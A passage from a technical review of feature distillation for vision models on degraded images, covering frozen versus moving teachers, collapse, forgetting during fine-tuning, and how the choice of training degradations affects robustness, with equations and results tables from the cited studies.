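| Blur, 9 | 73.9% | 59.7% | 74.8% |

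The supervised model did little better than chance on masked and noisy tissue, even when trained on labelled examples of that kind. Distilling first on masked photographs of dogs and teapots added almost 20 points, so at least some of what the student learned about masking applied to very different images. The student's advantage over contrastive inversion is harder to interpret, because it was 20 points under masking, where contrastive inversion had been the better method on ImageNet-100, but less than one point under blur, where contrastive inversion had been clearly worse.

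## Why the teacher's weights are kept frozen

Alexis and colleagues start with two identical copies of DINO, a teacher and a student, and train only the student. They could have trained both, or updated the teacher gradually as the student improved, as Meta did when pretraining DINO. Freezing the teacher avoids some serious problems with those alternatives. But a frozen teacher can't improve, and in some kinds of training that matters more than avoiding those problems.

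### Collapse

If training could adjust both networks to bring their features closer together, the easiest solution would be for both to output the same vector for every image. The loss would be zero, but the features would be useless, a failure researchers call collapse.

A frozen teacher rules it out, because its features keep varying from image to image. If the student outputs a constant, its best choice is the teacher's average feature vector, and the loss is then the variance of the teacher's features:

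$$\min_c\, \mathbb{E}\lVert c - f_\phi(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert f_\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}f_\phi(x)\rVert^2.$$

If the teacher's feature vectors have length 1 and their average has a squared length of 0.5, a student that always outputs this average has a squared-error loss of 0.5. The student can do better whenever the degraded images help predict how the teacher's features differ from the average.

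Training both networks could also cause a partial collapse. When several clean images share a degraded version, even the best student has some error left, because the teacher's features for those images differ. If a heron and a stork look the same once degraded, a teacher trained on the same loss could remove this error by giving both birds the same features. The loss would fall, but the teacher could no longer tell them apart even in sharp photographs.

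Some methods do learn from a moving teacher, with precautions. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced one called BYOL, in which a student predicts the teacher's features for a differently cropped and coloured version of the same image. The teacher's weights $\xi$ don't follow the gradient of the loss. After each step, they move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

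$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, the teacher is roughly an average of the student over its last 100 steps. The student also has a predictor, a small network that the teacher lacks. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for several kinds of teacher.

| Teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen, with random weights | 18.8% |
| Running average, $\tau$ = 0.999 | 69.8% |
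| Running average, $\tau$ = 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Running average, $\tau$ = 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Exact copy of the student at every step | 0.3% |

Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy, so the student that learned from an exact copy of itself had collapsed. A running average alone didn't prevent this, since accuracy was 0.2% without the predictor. Grill and colleagues could remove the running average if the predictor learned faster, but accuracy fell to 66.5%. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) describes the same trade-off in SimSiam, a similar method that has no running average and depends on a fast-learning predictor.

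DINO also uses a running average, and adjusts the teacher's outputs in two ways to prevent collapse, as *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes. Centering subtracts the average output, so that no single output can dominate for every image. Sharpening makes each output more concentrated, which keeps it from becoming uniform.

Freezing the teacher removes the need to choose how fast its weights change, a choice that can matter a great deal. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), a student that copied only the teacher's last layer reached 42.1% on a probe of its patch features with $\tau = 0.988$, and 62.2% with a slower teacher at $\tau = 0.9996$. Copying three earlier layers as well made the result much less sensitive to the teacher's speed.

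The student trained with a frozen random teacher avoided collapse and scored 18.8%, much better than the 1.4% the random network itself scored. 18.8% is still low, but a foundation model is a far better starting point than random weights.

### A limit on changes in zero-shot scores

CLIP computes zero-shot scores by comparing image features with text features trained to fit the original image model. If the image features change, the comparison becomes unreliable.

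Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, prove a limit on how much the scores can change. Their method, FARE, trains a copy of CLIP to resist adversarial perturbations while staying close to the original model's features. Let $u$ be the original model's feature vector for an image, $v$ the trained model's vector, and $t$ the text vector for a class. Their Theorem 3.1 is

$$|\cos(v,t) - \cos(u,t)| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\lVert u\rVert}, \frac{2}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)\lVert v-u\rVert.$$

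For example, if the original vector has length 10 and training moves it by a distance of 1, its cosine similarity with any text vector changes by at most 0.2.

The proof is short. The change in cosine can't exceed the distance between the two vectors after rescaling both to length 1, and this difference splits into two parts:

$$\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} - \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{u-v}{\lVert u\rVert} + v\left(\frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert} - \frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

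The first part has length $\lVert u-v\rVert/\lVert u\rVert$ and the second is no longer, so their sum has length at most $2\lVert u-v\rVert/\lVert u\rVert$. Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same bound with $\lVert v\rVert$ in the denominator.

The limit is about twice as large as it needs to be for small movements. Moving a vector of length 10 by 1 turns it by at most 5.7 degrees, which changes any cosine by at most about 0.1. A small change in scores can still change the answer. If heron scores 0.30 and stork 0.25, the theorem guarantees heron's lead only when the features move by less than 0.125.

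The proof uses only the vectors, so it also holds when $v$ is the student's response to a blurred image and $u$ is the teacher's response to the sharp original. The squared-error loss is then $\lVert v-u\rVert^2$, so a low loss on an image limits the change in its zero-shot scores. The limit becomes useless when too much information is missing. In the earlier example of a heron and a stork that blur to the same image, the student's best output is 0.71 away from each teacher vector of length 1, and the theorem limits the change in cosine only to 1.41.

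If the teacher's weights changed during training, the student could match the teacher closely while both drifted away from the features that the text vectors fit. The length of the feature vectors can also matter. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that a cosine loss doesn't constrain length, while multimodal language models such as LLaVA use CLIP's features without rescaling them. Training with squared error against a frozen teacher's features preserves both length and direction.

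### What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

Another way to let the teacher change is to train it on labels for the new task. This usually improves accuracy on images like the training ones, but it can considerably reduce accuracy on others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only a linear probe on its frozen features. They tested each method on images like the training ones and on ten collections that differed from them. For example, they trained one model on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

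| Training method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small linear example shows how fine-tuning can cause this. Suppose the input is two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained network computes the feature $0.71a + 0.71b$, which is correct apart from its scale, and a new output layer multiplies it by a number that starts at zero. $b$ is zero in every training example.

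Training a linear probe changes only the multiplier, which settles at 1.41 and gives the correct output, $a+b$. Fine-tuning also changes the feature's weight on $a$, but not its weight on $b$, because $b$ is always zero during training. With small training steps, the feature becomes about $1.13a + 0.71b$ and the multiplier 0.88. The output is then $a + 0.62b$, which fits the training data exactly but is wrong whenever $b$ isn't zero. Training the probe first avoids this problem because the multiplier already fits, so fine-tuning has no error to correct.

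Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Their measurements on a real network match it only loosely. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, only slightly less. Training the probe first reduced both movements to about a twentieth or less, as the theory predicts.

The advantage of frozen features also depends on their quality. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning beat the linear probe on shifted images, 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also did better when the new images closely resembled the training images.

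Training the probe first turned out to be only a partial remedy. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, tested six ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ten tasks. After each, they trained new linear probes on the other datasets and compared them with probes on the original CLIP. They then tried adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's features:

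$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ combines features from several layers, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linear probe first | Linear probe first, plus penalty |
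|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | −11.12 | −8.73 | −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits | −8.76 | −6.02 | +2.64 |
| Traffic signs | −5.90 | −0.94 | +1.27 |
| Satellite images | −5.72 | −3.75 | +1.32 |
| ImageNet | −1.26 | −0.87 | +0.35 |

The penalty only slightly lowered accuracy on the new task, house numbers, from 97.5% to 96.95%. Penalising changes to the weights instead was less effective. Accuracy on other datasets fell by 2.11 points after training on house numbers, and accuracy on traffic signs dropped from 98.5% to 95.0%. Two networks can have similar features even when their weights are quite different, so holding the weights in place restricts the model more than necessary.

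Mukhoti and colleagues found forgetting in several families of models, including DINOv2, though larger models forgot less. Their remedy is effectively distillation from a frozen teacher, with both networks seeing the same clean image. It is probably the best evidence that it is worth keeping a fixed copy of the original features during training.

Both studies concern training on labels, so they don't show that updating the teacher's weights is always harmful. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the distortion comes from training a new output layer from scratch, and feature distillation has no such layer.

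### A frozen anchor for training on noise

Lu and colleagues, whose students learn from both a frozen teacher and a moving one, call their procedure a noise curriculum because it starts with easier images and moves to harder ones:

1. Train a denoising program on the noisy images alone.
2. Pretrain a DINOv2 model on the denoised images.
3. Freeze a copy of its teacher.
4. Restart training on the original noisy images. Besides DINOv2's usual loss, pull the student's output for each noisy image towards the frozen copy's output for the denoised version.

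They tested this on ImageNet with random noise whose standard deviation, before clipping, equalled the full range of brightness. A linear probe on a DINOv2 model trained directly on these noisy images reached 51.0%. The curriculum without the frozen teacher raised this to 53.5%, and adding the teacher raised it to 55.8%, a total gain of 4.8 points. Another table gives 54.9% for the result with the teacher, so the teacher contributed either 2.3 or 1.4 points. At a lower noise level, where direct training reached 70.7%, the full procedure gained 1.4 points.

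A model trained and tested on denoised images did slightly better, at 57.2%, but it requires the denoiser at inference. On clean photographs, the student with the frozen teacher did better, scoring 65.6% to the other model's 64.1%. Lu and colleagues think denoising removes some useful detail, which a student trained on the noisy originals can still learn from.

The frozen teacher had to come from the same training run as the moving teacher. A separately trained replacement added only 1.1 points at a low weight. At a higher weight, it destabilised training and left the student worse than with no frozen teacher.

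This makes sense because DINOv2's loss compares scores over a long list of categories formed during training, and their order is arbitrary. Wading birds might be category 12 in one training run and category 40 in another. The moving teacher would then pull the student's output for a heron towards category 12, while the frozen teacher would pull it towards category 40.

The two models don't need identical weights to keep their categories aligned. In the ImageNet experiment, a common origin was enough. Lu and colleagues trained one model on denoised images for 30 passes, then made two copies. They kept training one copy on denoised images until it reached 100 passes, then froze it, and they switched the other to noisy images.

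Ordinary degraded-input distillation uses only a frozen teacher, so this conflict doesn't arise. A student can start from random weights and learn whatever coordinates the teacher uses, as Čuk and colleagues' students did. In Lu and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, a student and moving teacher that started from random weights scored below 20% even with the original frozen teacher.

### Anchoring a model to its own past

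DINOv3 also needed an anchor, although its images weren't noisy. As the 7-billion-parameter model trained with a moving teacher, its classification accuracy kept rising, but its segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, got worse after about 200,000 steps. Patch features were becoming similar to those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image.

After a million steps, Siméoni and colleagues applied their patch-similarity loss, using as the target an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the decline:

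$$\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

Each row of $X_S$ is one of the student's patch vectors, rescaled to length 1, and $X_G$ contains the checkpoint's patch vectors in the same form. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the student's similarities and the checkpoint's.

The segmentation score on ADE20k, a standard collection of scenes, rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the checkpoint received images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Checkpoints from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked equally well, but one from a million steps did worse because its patch features had already deteriorated, and an anchor keeps any faults it had when it was saved.

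The anchor isn't strictly a frozen teacher, since Siméoni and colleagues replaced it with the current moving teacher every 10,000 steps. When they distilled the finished model into smaller ones, they kept the teacher fixed, saw no decline in patch features and needed no anchor. The moving teacher may therefore have contributed to the original decline, but the smaller models might have been less prone to it anyway, as it had been milder in DINOv2.

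*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses a frozen anchor. Its developers saved a checkpoint at 200,000 steps, before the decline began, and trained for another 20,000 steps against it. The checkpoint receives larger images than the student does, without the colour changes, much as the teacher in degraded-input distillation receives a cleaner input.

The benefits are less predictable than one would expect from the segmentation scores. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested an anchor taken from the original DINO on two sizes of model. The anchor made the smaller model's patch features much better at matching the same point across different views. It didn't do this consistently in the larger model, but it helped the deeper layers retain information about each patch's appearance.

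### Direct comparisons of frozen and moving teachers

The closest direct comparison in vision favours freezing the teacher. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) masked large regions of videos and trained a student to predict the teacher's features for those regions from what was left. In V-JEPA 2, an established method, the teacher is a running average of the student. Li and colleagues instead trained a teacher to fill in missing pixels, froze it, and trained a new student to predict its features.

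V-JEPA 2 and the new method were each trained for 240,000 steps on the same 3.6 million videos, with the new method using 80,000 of its steps to train the teacher that was then frozen. Its student was 2.3 points more accurate on average across six benchmarks. The difference was largest on a test of recognising movements, where V-JEPA 2 scored 68.2% and the new method scored 74.9% with a model of the same size. V-JEPA 2 reached 73.7% when its developers trained it on a much larger collection, so freezing may mainly have helped the model make better use of limited data.

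The frozen teacher didn't have to be especially good. Students did best with a teacher that had trained for only 40,000 of the 240,000 steps, and a teacher with 300 million parameters produced better students than larger teachers. Li and colleagues can't fully explain what makes a good teacher.

Freezing also made training easier to monitor. The student's loss accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy among saved versions of one student. If the teacher also changes during training, the loss can fall because the student has improved or because the target has become easier to predict, so researchers need other ways to choose the best version. The accuracy benchmarks used undamaged video, however, so the results might differ for noisy or blurred video.

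In most experiments with language models, students do better when the teacher's weights are updated during training. The teacher in these experiments is usually a copy of the student that is given privileged information. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) compared three teachers on chemistry questions. The student scored 0.725 with the original model frozen as its teacher, and 0.765 when the teacher followed the student for 100 steps and was then frozen. It scored 0.806 with a teacher that was updated whenever training met certain conditions. Each figure comes from a single run. Training with the two frozen teachers was stable, but the students learned less.

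In several other experiments, a frozen teacher also did worse than one updated during training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a frozen teacher was stable but consistently worse than a running average, while using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that every schedule for updating the teacher beat a frozen one. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher gave lower accuracy than three updated ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

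In *PE-OPSD* (2026), an image generator at first learned as well from a frozen teacher as from one whose weights followed the student, but then levelled off at a lower score. A teacher that followed the student too quickly badly damaged the images. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a similar trade-off, in which frozen weights limit how far the student can improve, but weights that keep pace with the student provide no anchor.

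The difference probably comes from the purpose of training. The language models are meant to become better than the model they started from, so a teacher that stays at the original level eventually holds them back. A student that sees degraded inputs is meant to match the original model's performance on clean ones, so a limit at that level matters much less. The student models trained by Lu and colleagues came close to such a limit. After 500 passes through ImageNet-100, the student scored 57.6% on noisy images, compared with 57.0% for its frozen teacher on denoised ones. With a better teacher and 1,000 passes, both scored 59.6%.

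### Drift and unfamiliar domains

Freezing the teacher doesn't stop the student from drifting, because the loss constrains the student only on the inputs used in distillation. A student trained only on heavily blurred photographs could change its response to sharp ones without penalty, though it started as a copy of a model that handled them well. Even Pathak and colleagues' models, whose original weights stayed frozen, lost a little accuracy on full-size images.

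When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images with their penalty, its features also stayed close to the original ones on traffic signs and small everyday photographs, which weren't part of the training. But all of these images were clean, and closeness on blurred photographs may not carry over to sharp ones as easily. Giving the student some clean images during distillation directly constrains its features on them.

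A frozen teacher also can't improve in a domain it handles badly. CLIP performs poorly on some satellite and medical images, and a student that copies its features precisely will have the same weakness. Ravula and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the teacher as well as the student.

*DLink* (2026) compared a frozen teacher with one that kept training, using models of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. On a task with nine classes, the student's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 43.3% with the frozen teacher and 42.4% with the other, a difference within the variation between runs. Training the teacher improved some measures on a diagnostic task, but it gave no consistent gain across the four datasets and required more computing resources. The teacher's learning rate was only a thousandth of the student's, so the teacher may hardly have changed.

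It may be better to adapt the teacher first and then freeze it. In the chemistry experiment, freezing the teacher after 100 steps recovered about half the difference between the original frozen teacher and the moving one. For images, a developer could fine-tune the teacher on clean examples from the new domain, using Mukhoti and colleagues' penalty to limit forgetting, and then freeze it for distillation. However, clean images are scarce in the fields that Alexis and colleagues had in mind.

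## Choosing the degradations, and failure on unfamiliar ones

A frozen teacher's output on a clean image can serve as the training target for any degraded copy of that image, so the developer has to choose which degradations to apply. The choice matters because students learn to handle the degradations in their training data and often few others.

### Making the damaged copies

Most methods degrade the images in code during training, usually with noise, blur or masking, so the student sees a new version of each image on every pass. For weather, ImageNet-C adds artificial snow, frost or fog, and some newer methods use diffusion models to generate bad-weather images.

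The severity can be fixed or variable. Alexis and colleagues train each student at a single severity, such as 90% masking. Ravula and colleagues tried both, and training on a range of severities seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least at the mild end of the range. A student trained only on 50% masking correctly classified 85.9% of images masked at that level. A student trained on 50% to 95% masking correctly classified 86.1% of images at 45% masking, which is only slightly easier.

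A single image can also be given several kinds of damage. In one experiment, Ravula and colleagues applied blur and noise independently, each with probability 0.8, so about 64% of the images had both, 32% had one and 4% had neither.

The order in which degradations are combined matters. In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. A program that adds noise first and then blurs the image averages most of the noise away. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels divides independent noise by about $2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma$, so a 5-pixel blur reduces noise of 0.3 to about 0.017. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026) randomises the order. It puts each training image through up to 15 steps drawn from 18 operations, along with up to five rounds of resizing and JPEG compression, to imitate people repeatedly sharing a picture online.

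### Beyond the training severity

Ravula and colleagues tested students on worse damage than their training included. One student was trained on 50% to 95% masking and tested on 96% to 99%. Another was trained on noise of 0.1 to 0.3 and tested on noise of up to 0.5. Both lost accuracy as the damage increased, but they did better than supervised networks trained on the same ranges.

The supervised networks' accuracy fell much more steeply under masking than under noise. It was 56.8% at 96% masking, 39.3% at 97%, 11.0% at 98% and 2.0% at 99%; guessing would give 1%. Under noise, it fell from 72.3% at a noise level of 0.35 to 61.1% at 0.5.

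Going from 95% to 99% masking is a larger change than it looks, because it removes four-fifths of the remaining pixels and leaves only about 500 in a 224×224 image. It also cuts the image's average brightness to a fifth, which may confuse a network independently of the missing information.

For noise, the loss from unfamiliarity can be estimated. A supervised network trained at exactly 0.5 reached 71.4% at that level, about 10 points more than the network trained on 0.1 to 0.3. The images contained the same information in both cases, so those 10 points were recoverable. The gap was 15 points for networks pretrained on only 100 classes instead of all 1,000, which suggests that broader pretraining helps with stronger noise. Broader pretraining didn't consistently help with masking.

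Alexis and colleagues ran a similar test on students trained at a single severity, increasing the masking, noise and blur beyond the training levels. Their students also lost accuracy but remained clearly more accurate than the supervised model. Distillation therefore seems to keep its advantage somewhat beyond the training range, but the simplest precaution is to train on the most severe degradation expected in use.

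### Other kinds of damage

Changing the type of damage causes more trouble. Ravula and colleagues took the student trained on blur and noise and tested it on 19 types of corruption from ImageNet-C, including the benchmark's four extra types. They compared it with a supervised network trained only on clean images. The student was more accurate on six types and less accurate on 13, averaging 57.0% against the other network's 64.0%. The table shows some of the results.

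| Corruption | Supervised network, clean training | Student, blur and noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.7% | 66.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Motion blur | 59.4% | 44.4% |
| JPEG compression | 77.8% | 61.1% |
| Fog | 67.6% | 54.2% |
| Snow | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| Brightness | 86.0% | 72.6% |

The student did best on the four kinds of noise, frosted-glass blur, and pixelation, which all somewhat resemble the damage it was trained on. But it did worse than the other network even on Gaussian blur, which it had trained on, and was 13 points behind on brightness changes, which barely harm that network. This was probably partly because the student had seen so few nearly clean images that it had become worse at them. The two networks also had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on damaged images.

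Ravula and colleagues conclude that their method needs some advance knowledge of how the images will be degraded. Their proposal to fine-tune the teacher probably wouldn't help much by itself, because the teacher sees only clean images, and changing its features gives the student no information about degradations such as fog.

Networks trained without distillation also fail on unfamiliar degradations. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, each on one kind of distortion. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance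 on uniform noise.

Training on more kinds of degradation didn't prevent failure on unfamiliar ones. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight image types, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. The networks became accurate on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained only on that noise scored above 70%.

These networks had no broad pretraining, so a student that starts as a copy of CLIP or DINO should do better. The size of the improvement is harder to measure, because web photographs already include blur and JPEG compression. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are now familiar to models trained on such photographs. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a student will handle unfamiliar degradations. The paper introduces six artificial distortions designed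 to be new to these models, which were difficult for strong models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o.

Some results are more hopeful. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a training schedule modelled on human visual development made networks more resilient to various noises, blurs and weather effects. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) reversed the usual arrangement by training a teacher on 15 types of corruption and then freezing it. The student saw only clean images and learned to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities between images.

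The tests covered four held-out corruption types as well as clean images. When the teacher had learned a 10-class task and the student a 100-class one, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points, closing about a third of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images. However, the held-out types included speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and the teacher had trained on corruptions very similar to both.

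Results in image restoration are similar. *Bend the Basics* (2026) trained a restoration model on rain, haze, blur, Gaussian noise and low light, then tested it on JPEG damage, real camera noise and defocus blur. It beat a comparison model by about half a decibel on each, a modest gain. *QuReC* (2026) added unfamiliar noise to dark, hazy, snowy images. Restoration raised their structural similarity score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.431 to 0.682 with light noise and from 0.259 to 0.535 with noise three times as strong. Neither test measured whether a classifier could recognise what was in the restored images.

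### One student or several?

If students handle only familiar kinds of damage, a developer can train a separate student for each kind or one student for all of them. Alexis and colleagues train a separate student for each distortion and leave unknown or mixed damage to future work. Separate students take more storage, and someone or something has to identify the damage to choose the right one.

In theory, a single student can often do as well. Suppose $m_d(z)$ is the ideal specialist's output for a degraded image $z$ with damage of type $d$. The ideal general student, under squared error, outputs

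$$m(z) = \sum_d P(d \mid z)\, m_d(z).$$

If the type of damage is obvious from the image, the probability of that type is close to 1 and the general student matches the specialist for it. The general student loses accuracy only when the type is ambiguous, or when the network is too small or too briefly trained to learn everything.

Daultani and Larochelle (2024), in *Consolidating separate degradations model via weights fusion and distillation*, compared the options using JPEG compression, blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Their own method has four steps:

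1. Train a small classifier on clean images.
2. Make four copies and fine-tune each on one kind of damage.
3. Average the weights of the four specialists to get a starting point for the student.
4. Train the student on all four kinds of damage, using labels and the specialists' features as targets. The specialists are frozen and receive the clean images.

The table gives average accuracy over the four kinds of damage at a range of severities. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

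| Method | Networks to store | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right specialist for each image | 4 | 65.3% | 56.2% |
| Vote among all four specialists | 4 | 46.7% | 35.5% |
| One network fine-tuned on all the damage with labels | 1 | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 1 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| The average, then fine-tuned with labels | 1 | 63.3% | 53.8% |
| The average, then labels and distillation | 1 | 65.8% | 56.3% |

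The distilled student slightly beat the specialists on average, even though each specialist was tested on the damage it was trained for. Voting among the specialists did badly because three of the four usually hadn't been trained on the damage in the image. The JPEG compression specialist, for example, scored only 44.9% on blurred images from CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. But all the specialists did fairly well on JPEG compression, and training on Gaussian noise helped with salt-and-pepper noise.

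Averaging the weights produced a network no more accurate than chance, and starting the student from that network helped little. On CIFAR-10, the distilled student reached 89.6% accuracy when it started from the average and 89.5% when it started from the clean classifier. An ordinary network fine-tuned on all the degradations reached 88.2%, so most of the improvement came from distillation. Daultani and Larochelle didn't try the clean classifier as the only teacher, which would have shown whether the specialists were needed.

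The networks were small and each image had only one kind of damage, so the results may not carry over to large students or mixed damage. Still, the results give little reason to prefer specialists when the kinds of damage are known in advance.

### The cost on clean images

A student that trains only on damaged images can get worse at clean ones. Ravula and colleagues' networks, trained on noise of 0.1 to 0.3, show an early sign of this. When the test noise fell from 0.08 to 0.02, the supervised network's accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 77.9%, although the images were clearer. The distilled student's accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.7%.

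How much accuracy a network loses on clean images depends on how well the training degradations match those in the test. Nix, Burg and Sinz (2023), in *HARD*, trained a simple network on centred handwritten digits. It classified 98.4% of centred digits correctly but only 35.2% of shifted ones. Randomly moving, rotating and stretching the training digits raised accuracy on shifted digits to 81.0% but lowered it on centred ones to 92.1%. When the training shifts were the same as those in the test, accuracy was 86.5% on shifted digits and 98.1% on centred ones.

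The usual remedy is to leave some of the student's images undamaged. If a fraction $p$ of them are clean, the squared-error loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p)\,\lVert f_\theta(D(x)) - f_\phi(x)\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_\phi(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

When the student starts as a copy of its teacher, the second term is initially zero and grows only if the student's response to clean images changes. It works much like the penalty Mukhoti and colleagues used to limit forgetting during fine-tuning.

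"No damage" is then another type in the sum for the general student, so training on clean images needn't reduce accuracy on damaged ones if the student can tell them apart. It can't always do so, because a sharp photograph of a heron in real mist may look just like a clear photograph with artificial fog, and the teacher's features for the two originals will differ. The best student's output will be closer to the features of whichever case was more common in training, so $p$ should roughly reflect how often clean images will turn up in use.

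Daultani and Larochelle include clean images by letting the severity of blur and noise go down to zero. This range also includes mildly degraded images, which fixed settings like 90% masking leave out.

### Learned augmentations

A developer can train a program to find useful alterations instead of choosing them by hand. Nix and colleagues show why this is needed with a toy example in which the teacher is the function $\cos(x)$ and the student is a small neural network. If the training points cover only part of the number line, the student matches the curve there and fails outside. Blending pairs of training points fills the gaps between them but doesn't extend the range. Adding random noise extends it by a fixed margin. If the average and spread of the noise are learned, the noise can keep moving into regions where the student is still wrong.

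For images, they use a third network, the augmentor $g$, which produces an altered image $\tilde x = g(x)$. With $d$ for the mismatch between two outputs, it tries to maximise

$$\lambda_s\, d\big(f_\theta(\tilde x), f_\phi(\tilde x)\big) - \lambda_t\, d\big(f_\phi(\tilde x), f_\phi(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards images on which the student's output differs from the frozen teacher's. The second penalises images that change the teacher's output, and the constants $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ set the balance between the two terms. The student is trained to remove the difference, and training switches between the student and the augmentor whenever the student's loss on altered images crosses a threshold. The student also trains on images from earlier versions of the augmentor to prevent forgetting.

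A small vision transformer scored 44.7% on shifted digits after ordinary distillation and 84.1% after distillation with the augmentor, which was given no information about shifts. Accuracy on centred digits also rose slightly.

The results on common corruptions were much weaker. Nix and colleagues distilled a robust ImageNet classifier into two students, using strong conventional augmentations as the baseline. The best augmentor, which mixes patches from several images, lowered mean corruption error from 69.2 to 68.8 for one student and from 56.8 to 56.2 for the other. An augmentor that could only move, rotate and stretch images raised the errors to 73.1 and 62.2.

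A more basic problem with using this method for heavy damage is that the penalty limits the augmentor to changes the teacher already tolerates, whereas degraded-input distillation is most useful for damage the teacher can't handle. CLIP's features change drastically when 90% of an image's pixels are missing, so the penalty would discourage the augmentor from removing that many. One could drop the penalty and use the teacher's response to the clean image as the target, but something else would then have to stop the augmentor from erasing the picture.

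### Real damage and missing originals

Synthetic damage is convenient because it provides a perfectly aligned pair of images, but real damage is less uniform. Gaussian noise has the same strength across the whole image, while much of the noise in a real sensor varies with the amount of light. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Wang and colleagues describe two benchmarks: ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the geometry of each scene to make its corruptions more realistic, and another that combines corruptions in pairs. They caution that synthetic test sets don't cover all the variation in real images.

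Mixtures of degradations are a particular problem because most students train on one kind at a time. *SpaceDG* (2026) tests multimodal models on questions about scene layout and includes six realistic mixtures, such as haze with low resolution and motion blur. An unmodified model averaged 37.0% on them. Training on degraded images improved the results, especially for hazy long-range views, so some of what models learn from synthetic damage carries over to mixtures.

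A fair test uses degradations that were left out of training. *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images, draws on 35 transformations in 11 groups. It applies one to five of them to each test image, in random order and mostly at moderate strength, and records the exact sequence. Its training images don't go through this process, so a detector trained on them is tested on unfamiliar degradations. If a developer trained on the same 35 transformations, the score would mainly measure how well the training covered the test degradations.

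Sometimes no clean originals exist. The developer can distil on clean photographs of other subjects, as Alexis and colleagues did before adapting their students to distorted tissue images, or use denoised images as stand-ins. Some denoisers don't need clean images either. Noise2Noise, a method from 2018, learns from pairs of noisy pictures of the same scene. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two such pictures, with independent noise that averages to zero, then

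$$\mathbb{E}[y_2 \mid y_1] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y_1],$$

so a network trained to predict one noisy picture from the other learns the same thing as if it had been given the clean scene $x$.

This shortcut doesn't transfer directly to distillation. The noise averages to zero in the pixels, but a teacher's features aren't a linear function of the pixels, so its average response to noisy copies of a picture can be very different from its response to the clean picture. A student trained on those responses would learn the teacher's errors. Denoising the picture before passing it to the teacher is safer.

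A developer could also generate the clean images. *Score Distillation Beyond Acceleration* (2025) trains an image generator from corrupted examples alone, even when each has a different amount of noise. The developer could then give the generated images to the teacher and damaged copies to the student. The pairs would be perfectly aligned, but any detail the generator failed to recover would also be missing from the teacher's targets.

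## Segmentation and depth estimation in bad conditions

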